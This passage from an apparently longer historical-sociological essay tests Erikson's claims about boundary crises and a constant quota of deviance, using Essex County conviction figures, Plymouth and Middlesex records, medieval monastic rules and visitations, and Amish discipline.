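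Erikson could try to explain the war as another boundary crisis, because his theory counts new adversaries outside a group as a cause of such crises. But he also writes that a war, like a trial, can show a community its limits by drawing attention to the line between the group and its enemy. By that reasoning, the colonists should have had less need of imaginary enemies in Salem because they had a real one at York. The theory allows a war either to unsettle a boundary or to mark it, and gives no way to predict which will happen.

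### Finding the crisis before the persecution

Erikson started from three famous persecutions, looked at the years before each, and found a colony unsure of itself. To learn whether crises cause persecutions, he would also have had to start from the crises and count how many led to no persecution. His own chronology contains some cases that are hard to fit with that claim. King Philip's War, which began in 1675 against a confederacy of Indian tribes, was brutal and costly. The General Court responded with laws against long hair, wigs and Quaker meetings, which Erikson could fairly count as support, but nothing like the trials of 1692 followed. He also says that the sense of doom peaked in 1686, six years before anyone in Salem accused Tituba.

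Massachusetts was a small, quarrelsome colony three thousand miles from its king, so a historian could find a crisis shortly before almost any date. Suppose, using an invented figure, that five years in every six had a suitable upheaval in the preceding decade. Three persecutions that began in randomly chosen years would then all follow an upheaval with probability (5/6)³, or about 58 per cent. The fact that all three persecutions followed upheavals is therefore weak evidence for the theory, unless Erikson can show that such upheavals were rare.

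He also needs evidence of the crisis that is independent of the persecution. His definitions make this harder, since he writes that a boundary crisis will be reflected in altered patterns of deviance, and he identifies a crime wave by its excitement and alarm. The same agitation can then serve as evidence of both the crisis and the crime wave. Better evidence exists, and he uses some of it. The loss of a charter or a change of governor can be dated. In 1670 the colony's House of Deputies drew up a list of troubles that complained of decline from the founders' work and warned that the garden of the churches was turning back into a wilderness. The deputies' anxiety about what the colony had become is plain without any knowledge of the witch trials, but they were writing twenty-two years before those trials.

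The theory should also predict who will be persecuted. It fits Hutchinson and the Quakers, who challenged the rules that Erikson thinks were unsettled, but it fits Salem badly. In 1692 the natural targets for a colony in doubt about its charter and its churches were Anglicans and servants of the Crown, and the colonists had jailed the royal governor three years earlier. Instead, the special court hanged mostly farmers' wives and widows. Erikson's explanation, which he qualifies with "perhaps", is that people who had come to think of discipline as an inner matter would also think of deviance as inner possession.

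It is also unclear what boundary the witch trials marked. In 1697 Massachusetts held a day of fasting for what had gone wrong, and Samuel Sewall, one of the judges, stood in his Boston church while the minister read out Sewall's statement accepting blame. Erikson could reply that a community in a boundary crisis may look for its limits and fail to find them. But if trials that clarify a boundary and trials that the community later disowns both support the theory, it makes no prediction about results and can be tested only on its prediction about timing.

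To test that prediction, a researcher would have to decide beforehand which events count as a crisis and how soon a persecution must follow. Sociologists who later applied the boundary claim to lynchings and political purges had to find measures of this kind. Of the three Massachusetts episodes, the Antinomian controversy would probably do best on such a test. The Puritans went from opposition to governing in 1630, six years before the quarrel, and anyone who knew their theology could have guessed that the authority of ministers would cause conflict. It is much harder to imagine anyone in 1686, with the charter gone and an Anglican in charge, predicting that the colonists would turn on Rebecca Nurse.

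## Counting offenders in Essex County and Plymouth Colony

The constancy claim, that a community treats about the same share of its people as deviant over time, is the easiest part of *Wayward Puritans* to check because convictions can be counted. Historians can still argue about whether the people of Massachusetts were unsure of themselves in 1692. Erikson devoted a chapter to the constancy claim. Using the records of the Essex County Court, whose district included Salem, he found that the court had convicted between 3.50 and 3.64 of every 100 inhabitants in each five-year period from 1651 to 1680.

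Much of the steadiness in these figures depends on how he estimated the population, so they support the idea that a community has a quota of deviants less strongly than they seem to. However, the records also contain an odd fact about the Quakers that poor population estimates can't easily explain.

### Why there might be a quota

Erikson begins by pointing out that a community can punish only as many people as its constables, courts and prisons can handle. Their capacity sets an upper limit on the number of deviants. He thinks communities put a fairly steady amount of money and staff into this work because they expect a fairly steady amount of trouble. For the number of deviants to stay constant, there must also be a lower limit, and his best example of one comes from mental hospitals. When a hospital's waiting list grows too long, it discharges patients sooner. When the list gets too short,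 the hospital loses income and has too few patients for teaching, so it urges local doctors to refer more. The number of people who count as mentally ill therefore changes with the number of beds.

He calls the general rule "a kind of inverted Parkinson's law", after the joke that work expands to fill the time available. Communities adjust their definition of deviance until it yields about as many deviants as they have room for. If the police stopped most present crimes and doctors could cure most mental disorders, the courts and clinics would stay open and turn to conduct that nobody had minded before.

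The hospital example is persuasive because someone loses money when the beds are empty, but it is less obvious who suffers when a court has few cases. Erikson also observes that many judges sentence harshly when crime seems to be rising and leniently when it does not. He cites George Bernard Shaw's remark that a society determined to suppress crime would punish every offender as severely as it could, and infers that the authorities mean to keep crime within bounds rather than abolish it. But people may also refrain from hanging shoplifters because hanging is cruel. And if tougher sentences do control a rise in crime, they do so by changing how people behave, so the definition of crime would not have to change.

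Erikson's remaining argument does not depend on a community's equipment for handling deviants. At any time, he writes, a community regards its "worst" people as criminals and its "sickest" as patients, however mild their failings would look elsewhere, and he quotes Durkheim's passage on the monastery. Banishing or executing these people would not help, because others would take their place or the authorities would become interested in someone new. He says that England discovered this when it shipped its convicts to the colonies, though he gives no figures. But his argument requires a stronger claim than Durkheim's, that the community will go on punishing its worst few per cent however well they behave. His main reason to expect this is that the courts and prisons would otherwise stand idle.

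If courts and jails limit how many deviants a community can handle, the number of deviants should stay steady as the population grows, and their share should fall. A jail with twenty cells has the same capacity whether the county has 4,500 people or 9,000. The share stays constant only if the community expands its courts and jails in step with its population. A modern state might do that through its budget, but it is harder to imagine in a colony with one court per county.

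### One card for each offender

Erikson assumed that the county court's records contain practically every act of deviance in Essex. He estimated that the colony's higher court took only about one criminal case a year from the county, and the county's churches tried just 29 offences between 1630 and 1689. The county court dealt with almost any kind of behaviour. It fined Francis Usselton for cursing another man's pig, and Joseph Swett's wife for wearing a silk hood. It gave John Haverill, who lived alone, six weeks to move in with an orderly family. The colony expected neighbours to inform on each other. One minister reported his own son for seditious talk, and the magistrates were so reluctant to use a father as the accuser that they looked for other evidence.

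Flaherty (1981) argues in *Crime and Social Control in Provincial Massachusetts* that colonial law enforcement had only a limited capacity to deal with minor offences. By Erikson's definition, an offence that nobody punishes is not deviance, so unpunished offences don't make his count inaccurate. Masters' beatings of their servants are more of a problem for the count, because these were punishments too, but no court clerk recorded them.

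Erikson filled in a card for each offender and worked out two rates for each five-year period. The conviction rate is the number of convictions per 100 inhabitants, and the offender rate is the number of people per 100 inhabitants who were convicted at least once. A man convicted twelve times between 1652 and 1655 counts as one offender, while someone convicted in 1653 and 1657 counts once in each of two periods. When the court convicted a person of several offences on the same occasion, Erikson entered only the most serious.

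The offender rate depends on identifying individuals correctly, which was difficult. The court's clerks spelled Usselton's name in at least fourteen ways. A George Hampton stole a chicken in 1649 and a George Hampden was drunk in 1651, and they may have been the same man. In the records for 1679, a John Brown, son of John Brown, chose his grandfather John Brown as his guardian. Erikson checked births and deaths where he could, relied on his own judgement for the rest, and said that he must have made mistakes.

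Confusing people from different periods doesn't affect the rates, because he only had to tell people apart within the same five years. For example, it makes no difference whether the Hampton of 1649 was the Hampden of 1651. But ten wrong decisions in the same direction within 1661–65 would change that period's rate by 0.16, more than the gap between the highest and lowest rates in the series.

| Period | Convictions | Offenders | Estimated population | Convictions per 100 | Offenders per 100 |
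|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1651–55 | 190 | 161 | 4,500 | 4.22 | 3.60 |
| 1656–60 | 275 | 182 | 5,200 | 5.29 | 3.50 |
| 1661–65 | 394 | 222 | 6,100 | 6.46 | 3.64 |
| 1666–70 | 393 | 257 | 7,300 | 5.38 | 3.52 |
| 1671–75 | 391 | 324 | 8,900 | 4.38 | 3.64 |
| 1676–80 | 311 | 269 | 7,500 | 4.15 | 3.58 |

The conviction rate rises by half and then falls back. Erikson concedes that this hardly supports his theory, then turns to the offender rate, which does support it. His opening chapter mostly describes the quota as an amount of deviance, and convictions are the obvious measure of that. But his preface mentions a stable number of *offenders*, so the offender rate is a fair test of one of his claims. His theory was still loose enough that he could have claimed success if either rate had stayed flat.

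In three successive periods the court entered 394, 393 and 391 convictions, or about 79 a year, while the county's population grew by nearly half. These similar totals may be the best sign of any limit on the court's capacity, since a court with a fixed number of sitting days might produce them. But they may well be a coincidence, because the court entered far fewer convictions in the 1650s and fewer again after 1675.

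### Fifty-one Quakers

The bulge in convictions comes entirely from the Quakers, whom the colony was then trying to drive out. Erikson identified 51 people in the Essex records who probably had Quaker sympathies. They had 383 convictions between them, of which 364 were for offences against the church, almost always staying away from services. Without them, the conviction rate would have dipped during the persecution, to 3.58 in 1656–60 and 3.46 in 1661–65.

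Nearly all of these Quakers were new to the court, so they should have raised the offender rate as well. Erikson's figures imply that the court convicted about 45 of them in 1656–60, 46 in 1661–65 and 28 in 1666–70. Yet the offender rate stayed level, because the rate for everyone else fell. That rate dropped from 3.56 per 100 in the early 1650s to 2.63 in 1656–60, then rose to 2.89, 3.14 and, in 1671–75, 3.61 as the Quakers disappeared from the records. Erikson says it was almost as if other potential offenders had withdrawn for a time to make room.

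He considers whether the 51 were troublemakers who would have ended up in court for something else. Their records make this unlikely. The court had sentenced one of them for an unspecified offence in 1648, but the group had hardly any other convictions before or after the persecution. Even at its height, they committed almost no offences unconnected with their religion. He therefore prefers to think that they displaced other people. The magistrates may have been so alarmed by Quakers that they overlooked things they would normally have punished, or the uproar may have left other people less inclined to defy authority. He also mentions changing definitions of deviance, and does not choose between these possibilities.

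The drop in non-Quaker offenders is the best evidence in the chapter, and it is more robust than the flat offender rate. If the court had kept convicting non-Quakers at the rate of the early 1650s, it would have convicted about 230 people in 1656–60, including Quakers, but it convicted 182. The shortfall of 48 is more than three times the typical chance variation in numbers of this size. A modest error in the population estimate would not explain it either. For the non-Quaker rate to have stayed level, the county's population would have to have been about 3,850 in the late 1650s, which is lower than it was at the beginning of the decade.

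Convictions for fornication fell from 0.78 per 100 inhabitants in 1651–55 to 0.44 in 1661–65, and those in a mixed category of rare and unrecorded offences fell from 1.29 to 0.67. By the late 1670s the fornication rate had risen to 1.02. *Shifting Concerns* (Pruett 2011), a University of Tennessee student paper on the same records, found a similar pattern, with 17 fornication cases in 1651–55, 15 in 1661–65, when the county was larger, and 61 in 1676–80.

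Fornication is a useful offence to look at because the birth of a child often provided the evidence. The category included married couples whose first child arrived too soon after the wedding. It seems more likely that magistrates who spent their days on Quakers let some of these early births pass than that the Quaker disturbances made young people more chaste. That would fit the explanation that the court was distracted. The age of the population may also explain the change. The rates are per 100 inhabitants of every age, and a colony growing largely by births has many children in it. If the county had relatively few young adults around 1660 and many more in the 1670s, the fornication rate would have fallen and risen without anyone changing how they behaved or what they punished.

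The figures for separate offences are not very reliable. Erikson's rates imply about 35 convictions for fornication in 1651–55, twice as many as Pruett's 17 cases, probably because Erikson counted both members of a couple. They also imply only about six convictions in those years for disturbing the peace, a category that includes drunkenness, but Pruett found 19 sentences for drunkenness alone between 1651 and 1656. The rule of entering only the most serious offence may explain part of the difference.

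Even if the magistrates were distracted, the displacement doesn't show that they had a quota. The court clearly had room for more cases, since it entered more than twice as many convictions in 1661–65 as it had ten years before. People preoccupied with one danger pay less attention to others, even in a community with no tendency to keep its number of deviants constant. Cases in which a large group of offenders suddenly leaves would help distinguish distraction from a quota. Something close to this happened in Essex when the Quaker prosecutions ended, and the rate for everyone else did then rise. But it rose only to about where it had started, as it would have if the magistrates were simply returning to their usual business.

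### How many people lived in Essex County?

The colony never took a census, so Erikson had to estimate the population from other sources. He took estimates for the whole colony from Joseph Felt, who had worked them out from old records in 1845, and drew straight lines between them. He then estimated Essex's share of the colonists from the share of men or money that the General Court demanded from the county. That share averaged 30 per cent in fourteen levies between 1633 and 1645. It was 25 per cent in the next surviving levy, in 1675, and 18 per cent in one in 1685.

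The estimate for the last period is the most doubtful. Felt's estimates stop in 1673, and King Philip's War began two years later. Erikson assumed that the war had cancelled out the colony's growth, leaving it with 35,650 people in 1678, the same as in 1673. He called this a guess, based only on knowing that the war was extremely destructive. He set the county's share at 21 per cent, reasoning that Essex had lost many men in the fighting and that other inhabitants had been killed in raids or moved away. This gives the figure of 7,500.

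Other choices are just as reasonable. The following calculations are not his, but they use only his published numbers. If the county's share fell steadily from 25 per cent in 1675 to 18 per cent in 1685, it would have been 22.9 per cent in 1678, giving about 8,160 people and an offender rate of 3.3. If the share was still 25 per cent, the rate was 3.0. If it was 21 per cent but the colony had lost a tenth of its people, the rate was 4.0. His choice is sensible enough, since the war came early in the decade and would have done its damage by 1678. He prints an offender rate of 3.58, but the rate for those years could have been anywhere from 3.0 to 4.0.

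Erikson's population figure for 1661–65 also seems to be a mistake. He has 22,800 colonists, but a straight line between Felt's estimates for 1654 and 1665 gives that value for 1664 and about 22,100 for 1663, the middle of the period. Using 22,100 raises the offender rate for those years to about 3.7. If we interpolate linearly throughout, for both the colony's population and the county's share of it, and keep Erikson's guess that the colony had stopped growing by 1678, the six rates become 3.7, 3.6, 3.8, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.3.

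That is still fairly steady for a county that nearly doubled in size, but one would expect that even without a quota if the laws, the court and people's habits stayed much the same for thirty years. The constancy claim is interesting only where something changes and the rate doesn't. The one clear case in Essex is the arrival of the Quakers.

### Rates too steady for chance

The printed offender rates are also steadier than we would expect even if the true rate had never changed. If everyone in Essex had the same fixed chance of being convicted in any five-year period, the number of offenders would still vary by luck, typically by 13 to 18 people either way for counts of this size. Erikson's six counts are all within about five of what a constant rate would give.

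Statisticians measure this with chi-squared, which adds up the squared gaps between the observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count:

$$\chi^2=\sum_{i=1}^{6}\frac{(O_i-E_i)^2}{E_i}$$

Here *O* is the number of offenders in a period and *E* is the number that a constant rate would produce. Six counts and a rate estimated from the same data leave five degrees of freedom, so chance alone would give a value of about 5 on average. The Essex figures give 0.32, and chance produces a value that low only about 3 times in 1,000.

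If the court was somehow aiming at a fixed share of the population, the counts could vary less than they would by chance. But to keep the rate within about 2 per cent of its average, the magistrates would have needed to know how many people lived in the county, and nobody did. The mechanisms Erikson proposes, such as overworked courts and elastic definitions, are much too imprecise for this. They would be expected to produce a roughly stable rate, with the usual chance variation.

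People who appear in more than one period also make the rates more alike, because the same offenders are counted in neighbouring periods, but there are too few of them to explain much. Erikson reports that the court convicted 1,369 people of 2,382 offences over the longer period from 1641 to 1682. At most 428 of those offences fall outside the years in the table, so its 1,415 entries must include at least 941 different people, and the average offender appears in at most about one and a half periods. Other features of the records should have made the counts vary more than they would if convictions were independent, because courts convicted couples together and Quakers in groups.

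I think the most likely explanation, apart from coincidence, is the population estimates. Someone who already knows the number of offenders can easily choose, from several defensible population figures, the one that looks right, without meaning to deceive. With the same offender counts and the straight-line population estimates above, chi-squared rises to 2.7, and chance gives a value that low about a quarter of the time. The unusual steadiness therefore comes from the population figures he divided by.

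### When whipping became optional

Even an accurate offender rate counts every conviction the same, though punishments in Essex changed a great deal over these thirty years. Of the 36 fornication cases that Pruett found in the 1650s, 19 ended in a sentence of whipping, sometimes with a fine as well. In the 1670s only 10 of 110 did, and in more than half the offender could choose between a whipping and a fine. In 1673 the court sentenced a servant named Mary Greely to a whipping, then changed it to a fine at her master's request. Pruett concludes that the magistrates had come to see fornication less as a sin and more as a practical problem, chiefly that of who would support the child.

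This need not trouble Durkheim, who had told Tarde that an act can remain a crime while its penalty becomes milder, but it is harder to reconcile with the constancy claim. For Erikson, the sanctions that make someone a deviant also move that person into a separate place in society. A public whipping by the constable does that to a woman, but a fine probably does not do it to a couple whose first baby was born too soon after the wedding and whose neighbours have paid the same fine. If so, the community was treating fewer people as real deviants in the 1670s than in the 1650s, even though the offender rate was the same.

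### Plymouth, Middlesex and two quiet towns

Erikson ended his chapter by saying that if other communities showed a similar pattern, sociologists would have to consider whether societies somehow need their quota of deviants. In 1985 two American sociologists published a test using data for the whole of Plymouth Colony, just south of Massachusetts Bay, from 1633 to 1679. They found that the volume of deviance had changed over time. They accepted that the Essex offender rate looked very stable, but considered one county over thirty years a very limited test, and suggested rethinking the hypothesis.

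If the constancy claim fails in Plymouth, the failure would be hard to explain away, because the colony was so similar to Essex County. Its founders were Separatists, Puritans who had broken with the Church of England entirely, and they lived through the same decades as the Essex settlers under much the same conditions. Plymouth was still a young colony in 1633, and a quota may appear only once courts and customs have settled. But Erikson made no exception for young colonies, and Essex was itself only about twenty years old when his series begins.

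Later Massachusetts records also count against a steady rate of deviance. In Middlesex County, which bordered Essex, Flaherty counted 206 offences before the ordinary criminal court in 1720–24 and 120 in 1740–44. The province's population rose from about 100,000 to 169,000 over roughly the same period. If Middlesex grew as fast as the rest, its rate of offences fell by nearly two-thirds. Flaherty counted offences rather than offenders, and the Essex figures show that the two can change differently. But most of the earlier offences were fornication, for which a court was unlikely to convict the same person many times in five years.

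The details give Erikson a little support. Fornication cases fell from about 129 to 34, while the later list includes about 31 cases of killing wild deer, an offence important enough by then for Flaherty to give it its own category. The court may have begun to look for something else to punish. If so, the deer cases replaced only about a third of the lost fornication cases, and killing deer was not obviously a milder version of the same fault.

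As crime declined, civil lawsuits multiplied. One Middlesex court went from an average of seven cases a session in the first decade of the century to seventy-five in the fifth. When the province's highest court sat in the county in January 1742, it had 115 civil cases and three criminal ones, none of which went to trial. Under the inverted Parkinson's law, a legal system with time to spare should have found new deviants, but these courts were kept busy by civil suits instead.

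In the same highest court, the trend depends on what one counts. Between the 1720s and the 1740s, new prosecutions fell from 12.5 to 9.2 a year per 100,000 people, while convictions rose slightly, from 4.7 to 5.3. Supporters of the constancy claim could cite the convictions and critics the prosecutions, but the whole province had only five to nine convictions a year, too few to make a strong case for either side.

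If communities have quotas, single towns should have them too. Flaherty found 37 witchcraft prosecutions against people from Andover in the highest court in 1693, and no further cases of any kind from the town in that court until after 1729. Andover may still have had deviants, since its lesser offenders would have gone before the county court. Dedham, one of the larger and richer towns in the province, is a better example because Flaherty also checked its county court. In sixteen years for which he had records, from 1726 to 1731 and 1744 to 1753, the town had 19 cases, with none in eight of those years.

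Churches and families in Dedham no doubt corrected people without going to court, and with so few cases, some years would have none by chance. But Flaherty attributes the province's low level of serious crime to a homogeneous population, settlement in compact townships, effective prosecution of serious offences, and the efforts of families and local leaders to keep people in order. On his account, these made people behave better, so the courts had fewer offenders to punish. He does not think the province had a fixed amount of deviance that merely went unrecorded.

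## Monasteries and other communities of strict believers

Real monasteries had the power to judge and punish that Durkheim's imaginary one needed. Some religious orders wrote down what they punished and how, and in the thirteenth century an archbishop kept a diary of what he found when he inspected the religious houses of Normandy. Durkheim was right that such communities punish very small faults. But these faults seem to have caused much less scandal than he supposed, and serious offences, which he had assumed would be absent, still occurred.

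### A psalm for a spilled drink

Benedict of Nursia wrote his rule for monks in Italy in about 530. Fordham University's *The Rule of St. Benedict* describes it as the text that came to define communal monastic life throughout the West. Its first penal chapter, *Excommunication for Faults* in Saint Meinrad Archabbey's translation, hardly mentions particular acts. It deals with a brother who is stubborn, disobedient, proud or a grumbler, or who despises his seniors' instructions. His seniors warn him twice in private and then rebuke him in front of everyone. If he still does not change, they beat him if he is unruly and otherwise excommunicate him, which in a monastery meant shutting him out of part of the common life.

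A monk who commits a lighter fault must eat alone. Under *The Requirements for Each Type of Excommunication*, the next chapter of the same translation, he eats at the ninth hour if the others eat at the sixth, and he may not lead a psalm or read aloud in the oratory until he has made amends. A brother guilty of a more serious fault loses the others' company altogether. Anyone who talks to an excommunicated brother without the abbot's permission receives the same punishment, according to a chapter printed in Latin and French in the Bibliothek der Kirchenväter's *La règle de Saint Benoît*.

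*The Holy Rule of St. Benedict* also covers much smaller faults. A monk who comes late to the night prayers has to stand last, or in a place apart where everyone can see him. One who makes a mistake in a psalm must humble himself on the spot, and one who breaks or loses something must report it. Either is punished more heavily if he fails to own up. The community expels a monk only after warnings, excommunication, beatings and prayers have all failed, and the Rule allows a monk who has left to come back up to three times.

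The Dominicans, an order of preaching friars, went into more detail. Brooke writes in *Ancient Constitutions of the Order of Friars Preachers* that Dominic composed their first constitutions in 1216. The friars' assemblies kept revising them over the next twenty-odd years. The English translation in tenbunderen.be's *Engelse vertaling van de oudste constituties (1215-1237)* has five grades of fault.

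| Grade | Examples | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter | Spilling a drink, sleeping in a lecture, guffawing, leaving books untidy | A psalm or two, or a whipping and a psalm, or more if the superior thinks fit |
| Heavy | Laughing in choir, using foul language, often gazing at trifles on the road | The same |
| Grave | Telling a deliberate lie, insulting a brother, riding a horse without permission or need | Three corrections before the assembled friars and three days on bread and water |
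| More grave | Hitting someone, open rebellion, a sin of the flesh, secretly keeping a forbidden gift | As many strokes as the prior sees fit, the lowest place in the house, and bread and water at a separate bare table |
| Most grave | Admitting guilt but refusing the penalty | Expulsion |

A friar who committed a grave fault and waited for somebody else to accuse him got one more correction and one more day on bread and water. If he had complained about his food or clothes, he also went without that food or garment for forty days.

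The friars had a separate scale of penalties for talking when they should have been silent. For each of the first two offences, a friar said a psalm and the Lord's Prayer. For each of the next three he was whipped, and for each of the sixth and seventh he spent a day on bread and water. The eighth counted as a first offence. The count also restarted whenever the friars met in chapter, the assembly at which they confessed their faults and accused each other, and they could hold one every day. Criminal courts usually punish a repeat offender more and more severely, but these friars restarted the count, as if they expected people to talk and were not very shocked by it. Making a habit of it was still a grave fault.

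Durkheim could accept the mild penalties, since his reply to Tarde had allowed for them. But the scandal he predicted is hard to see in a list with five grades, in which the friars ranked spilling a drink as less serious than hitting someone.

It is also doubtful that the friars became strict about spilled drinks because worse faults had become rare, since their constitutions deal with worse faults too. The prologue gives another reason for writing down every rule, "lest through neglect of the smallest detail we gradually fall away." This is closer to Tarde's account of small faults than to Durkheim's. In 1236 the order did become stricter about one small fault. Its general chapter ruled that a friar who deliberately broke silence at a meal must drink only water, in front of everyone, and be whipped, and that no superior could excuse him. Legislators tend to write that sort of clause when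 people keep breaking a rule and their superiors keep letting them off, so the ruling was probably not a response to better conduct.

The Dominicans prescribed expulsion only for refusing punishment. Benedict's typical offender also refused correction. A friar could spill drinks and fall asleep in lectures for years and remain a member, as long as he lay down on the floor when accused and accepted the psalm he was given as a penalty. So a community can punish a long list of faults and still exclude almost nobody.

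### The Archbishop of Rouen's diary

Eudes Rigaud became Archbishop of Rouen in 1248 and spent the next twenty-one years travelling round his diocese, questioning monks, nuns and priests and writing down what he learned. Eileen Power (1922), in *Visitation of Nunneries in the Diocese of Rouen by Archbishop Eudes Rigaud*, examined his notes on fourteen convents. He visited some only once and others more than a dozen times, and her figures add up to 104 visits.

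Most of the faults he noted were minor or amounted to bad housekeeping. The nuns ran up debts and kept no proper accounts. They ate in their own rooms, locked their boxes and rushed through the psalms. At St Aubin they owned hens individually and quarrelled over them. He ordered them to keep the hens in common, but two years later they had done nothing. He told the nuns of Caen to get rid of their caged larks, and six years later he found caged birds there again. At St Amand he had to repeat a ban on silk embroidery eight times between 1254 and 1267.

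Serious wrongdoing was less common but not rare. Power reports charges of sexual misconduct against nuns at five of the fourteen convents, and at eleven of the 104 visits. The worst entry, from 1249, concerns the priory of Villarceaux, a house of twenty-three nuns and three lay sisters. Three of the women had become pregnant, and eight others were reputed to have had affairs with particular men, among them a carter, a knight and several priests. Rigaud recorded in the same entry that the nuns scented their veils with saffron. At St Aubin in 1256 he took the veil from two nuns for fornication. He sent a third to a leper house because people said she had encouraged one of the affairs and supplied herbs to end the resulting pregnancy.

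These figures could be too high or too low. They could be too high because a nun was "ill-famed" if people talked about her, and at St Saens in 1264 the nuns denied the worst of the rumours and Rigaud could not prove them. They could be too low because he could record only what somebody told him. In 1259 he found so much disorder at the same priory that Power finds it hard to believe it had all arisen in the two years since his last visit. Either way, a strict rule and regular inspections did not rid these convents of grave offences, so they differ from the community in Durkheim's thought experiment, which has none.

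Houses of men had similar problems. University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Excerpts from the Visitation Register of Eudes (in Latin, Odo) Rigaud* describes a prior at Ouville who sometimes got so drunk that he lay out in the fields, and who was rumoured to have relations with several women. Two monks at Gisors had done nothing worse than eat meat, skip fasts, wear unauthorised furs and sleep on feather beds. At the priory of Beaulieu, Rigaud found everything in good condition. An editor selected these entries, so they show the range of what Rigaud found among monks but not how often he found it.

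Rigaud did not react to small faults as other people react to crimes. When a former prioress of Villarceaux kept a bird that annoyed the older nuns, he ordered her to remove it, and she answered so rudely that he recorded his great displeasure. He generally reserved the word "scandal" for suspected affairs. At St Amand, a nun who gave away part of her wine without permission was to go without wine the next day, a much lighter punishment than the leper house.

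Montivilliers and the great abbey at Caen come closest to Durkheim's monastery, because Power reports no sexual misconduct at either. If good conduct makes a community more sensitive, these two should have been stricter than the rest about minor faults. Rigaud's visits to Montivilliers offer a hint of this. He found nothing wrong on his first visit, in July 1248, but in the 1260s he was writing about curled hair, squirrel fur, knives with silver handles, and an abbess who was slow to give her nuns their ginger. But he had already objected to furs and long hair at Villarceaux in 1249, in the same entry as the pregnancies. He seems to have applied much the same standard to the best houses and the worst, and he may just have looked more closely at Montivilliers as he got to know it.

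Rigaud was also an outsider, whereas Durkheim's prediction is about what the community's own members would find intolerable. The nuns were often quite tolerant. Their rule required them to accuse each other of faults in chapter, but at Montivilliers they did not. At Caen only a few chosen nuns made accusations, and only against the younger ones. Power points out that this amounted to overlooking each other's small faults, and that the duty to expose them caused a good deal of ill feeling. Rigaud had to warn the abbess of Montivilliers not to bear a grudge against one of her nuns for something the nun had said in chapter.

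Durkheim did not allow for the fact that people who will share a dining room for the next thirty years have a strong reason to let small faults pass, however much they respect the rule. Nine of the twelve convents that Rigaud visited more than once had trouble with quarrels, and at Bival in 1254 he found two pairs of nuns who were not on speaking terms. He made them kiss and reconcile, and threatened to excommunicate the first nun to mention what the quarrel had been about. The Dominicans likewise counted it a grave fault to reproach a brother for something he had already made amends for, and they taught their novices to assume that a brother who seemed to be doing wrong meant well.

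### Shunning among the Amish

The Amish, a Protestant group who baptise only adults, still discipline members for breaking church rules. At baptism a member promises to obey God and the teachings of the church for life. According to Elizabethtown College's *Church Discipline*, if a member breaks that promise and will not confess, the elders advise him and then put him on probation. If he still refuses, the congregation may vote to excommunicate him. The vote must be unanimous, according to Amish America's *Shunning*.

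Shunning usually follows. Other members may still talk to the offender, but they do not accept rides or goods from him or sit with him at meals. Benedict and the Dominicans also made offenders eat apart, so religious communities have used this punishment for about fifteen centuries. It takes almost no effort to impose, and in a community that eats together everybody sees it every day.

The Amish disagree among themselves about how strictly to shun. Amish America's *Why do the Amish practice shunning?* recounts that the group began with such a disagreement, when Jakob Ammann broke away from the Mennonites in the late seventeenth century. Christianity Today's *Church Life* gives two reasons for excommunication in these churches. Members hope the offender will repent, and they want to keep the church pure and give outsiders no cause to speak ill of it. The second reason is close to Erikson's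 boundary claim, except that Erikson describes an effect that punishers need not intend, and these believers do intend it.

Amish America's *Can Amish leave and come back?* explains that members are excommunicated only if they break a rule and then refuse to change. Peaceful Societies, a website on nonviolent communities, reports a panel at which David Weaver-Zercher, who has written about the Amish, said that the breach itself is usually trivial. He said the church worries about the attitude it suggests, which could weaken the whole community. Massachusetts magistrates had worried about Quakers' hats for much the same reason.

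In 2006, Amish families in Pennsylvania publicly forgave a gunman who had killed five of their schoolgirls, yet the Amish also shun their own members. Weaver-Zercher's explanation was that forgiving an outsider is different from disciplining a member who has broken a vow. This distinction fits poorly with Durkheim's view that people react according to how strongly an act offends their shared feelings. The example is limited evidence, because the gunman had killed himself and nobody had to decide whether to punish him. But it suggests that the Amish judge members by what they have promised as well as by what they have done.

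Amish America describes excommunication as a last resort that members impose with reluctance. Some bans for minor transgressions are temporary. All other bans last for life unless the offender confesses and mends his ways, in which case the church takes him back. Such returns are not too common once a person has left, according to Amish America. Neither Amish America nor Elizabethtown College gives the number of members a congregation excommunicates, so these accounts cannot show whether the proportion stays constant.

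### Choosing the members

The Dominicans admitted nobody under eighteen. Three friars examined each candidate's character and knowledge, and a majority of the house had to agree to take him. He then usually spent at least six months on probation, so that he could try the life and the others could get to know him. The Amish leave more of the choice to the candidate, but someone who grows up in an Amish family and leaves before baptism never comes under church discipline. In both communities, many of the people who would have found the rules hardest to follow never became members.

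A strict rule also attracts people who want to live under one. A friar who disliked idle laughter may have disliked it before he joined, in which case the absence of thieves and murderers in the friary did not make him strict. A whole society cannot recruit its members this way, because most of them were born into it. It also has to deal with its own worst offenders, whereas an Amish congregation can leave the state to prosecute a murderer.

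Monasteries could also send their troublemakers elsewhere. In 1248 Rigaud moved two monks with a reputation for sodomy from the abbey of Jumièges to other monasteries. The prioress of St Saens kept a nun called Marie d'Eu at a small dependent house. When Rigaud ordered her to bring Marie back, she objected that Marie was a scold who might upset the whole convent, but he insisted. In 1265 he found everyone at St Saens living in discord, especially Marie and the prioress. Sending such people away makes a monastery look more peaceful without reducing the number of difficult people in Normandy.

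The convents that Rigaud inspected chose their members less carefully than the Dominicans did. Many nuns arrived as girls, and he let them take their vows at fourteen. Some convents took in girls for their dowries or because a powerful patron sent them. At Villarceaux in 1249, only four of the twenty-three nuns had properly taken their vows. Less careful selection may help explain why these convents had so many of the offences found in the outside world. Poverty may also have contributed, since four of the five convents with charges of sexual misconduct were always in financial difficulty.

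Selection therefore makes these communities poor evidence for the shifting-threshold claim, because they punished small faults from the start and their members had agreed to it. But it makes them better evidence for the universality claim. If people who chose each other, took vows and could expel anyone who defied them still needed a list of punishments, a society that has to keep everybody probably needs one too.

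### Twenty-nine church trials

The Puritan churches of Massachusetts also chose their members. In *Delinquent Saints*, Emil Oberholzer (1956) studied how these churches disciplined them. Drawing on Oberholzer, Erikson reported that the churches of Essex County tried 29 offences from 1630 to 1689, or about one every two years. The county court entered 1,954 convictions between 1651 and 1680 alone.

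The churches had the means to punish people. They could admonish a member, suspend him from communion, ask him to confess in public or excommunicate him, and they gave even the excommunicated a chance to return, as the Congregational Library's *We do Give up ourselves to one another* explains. If saints are as sensitive to small faults as Durkheim thought, the churches should have tried far more than 29.

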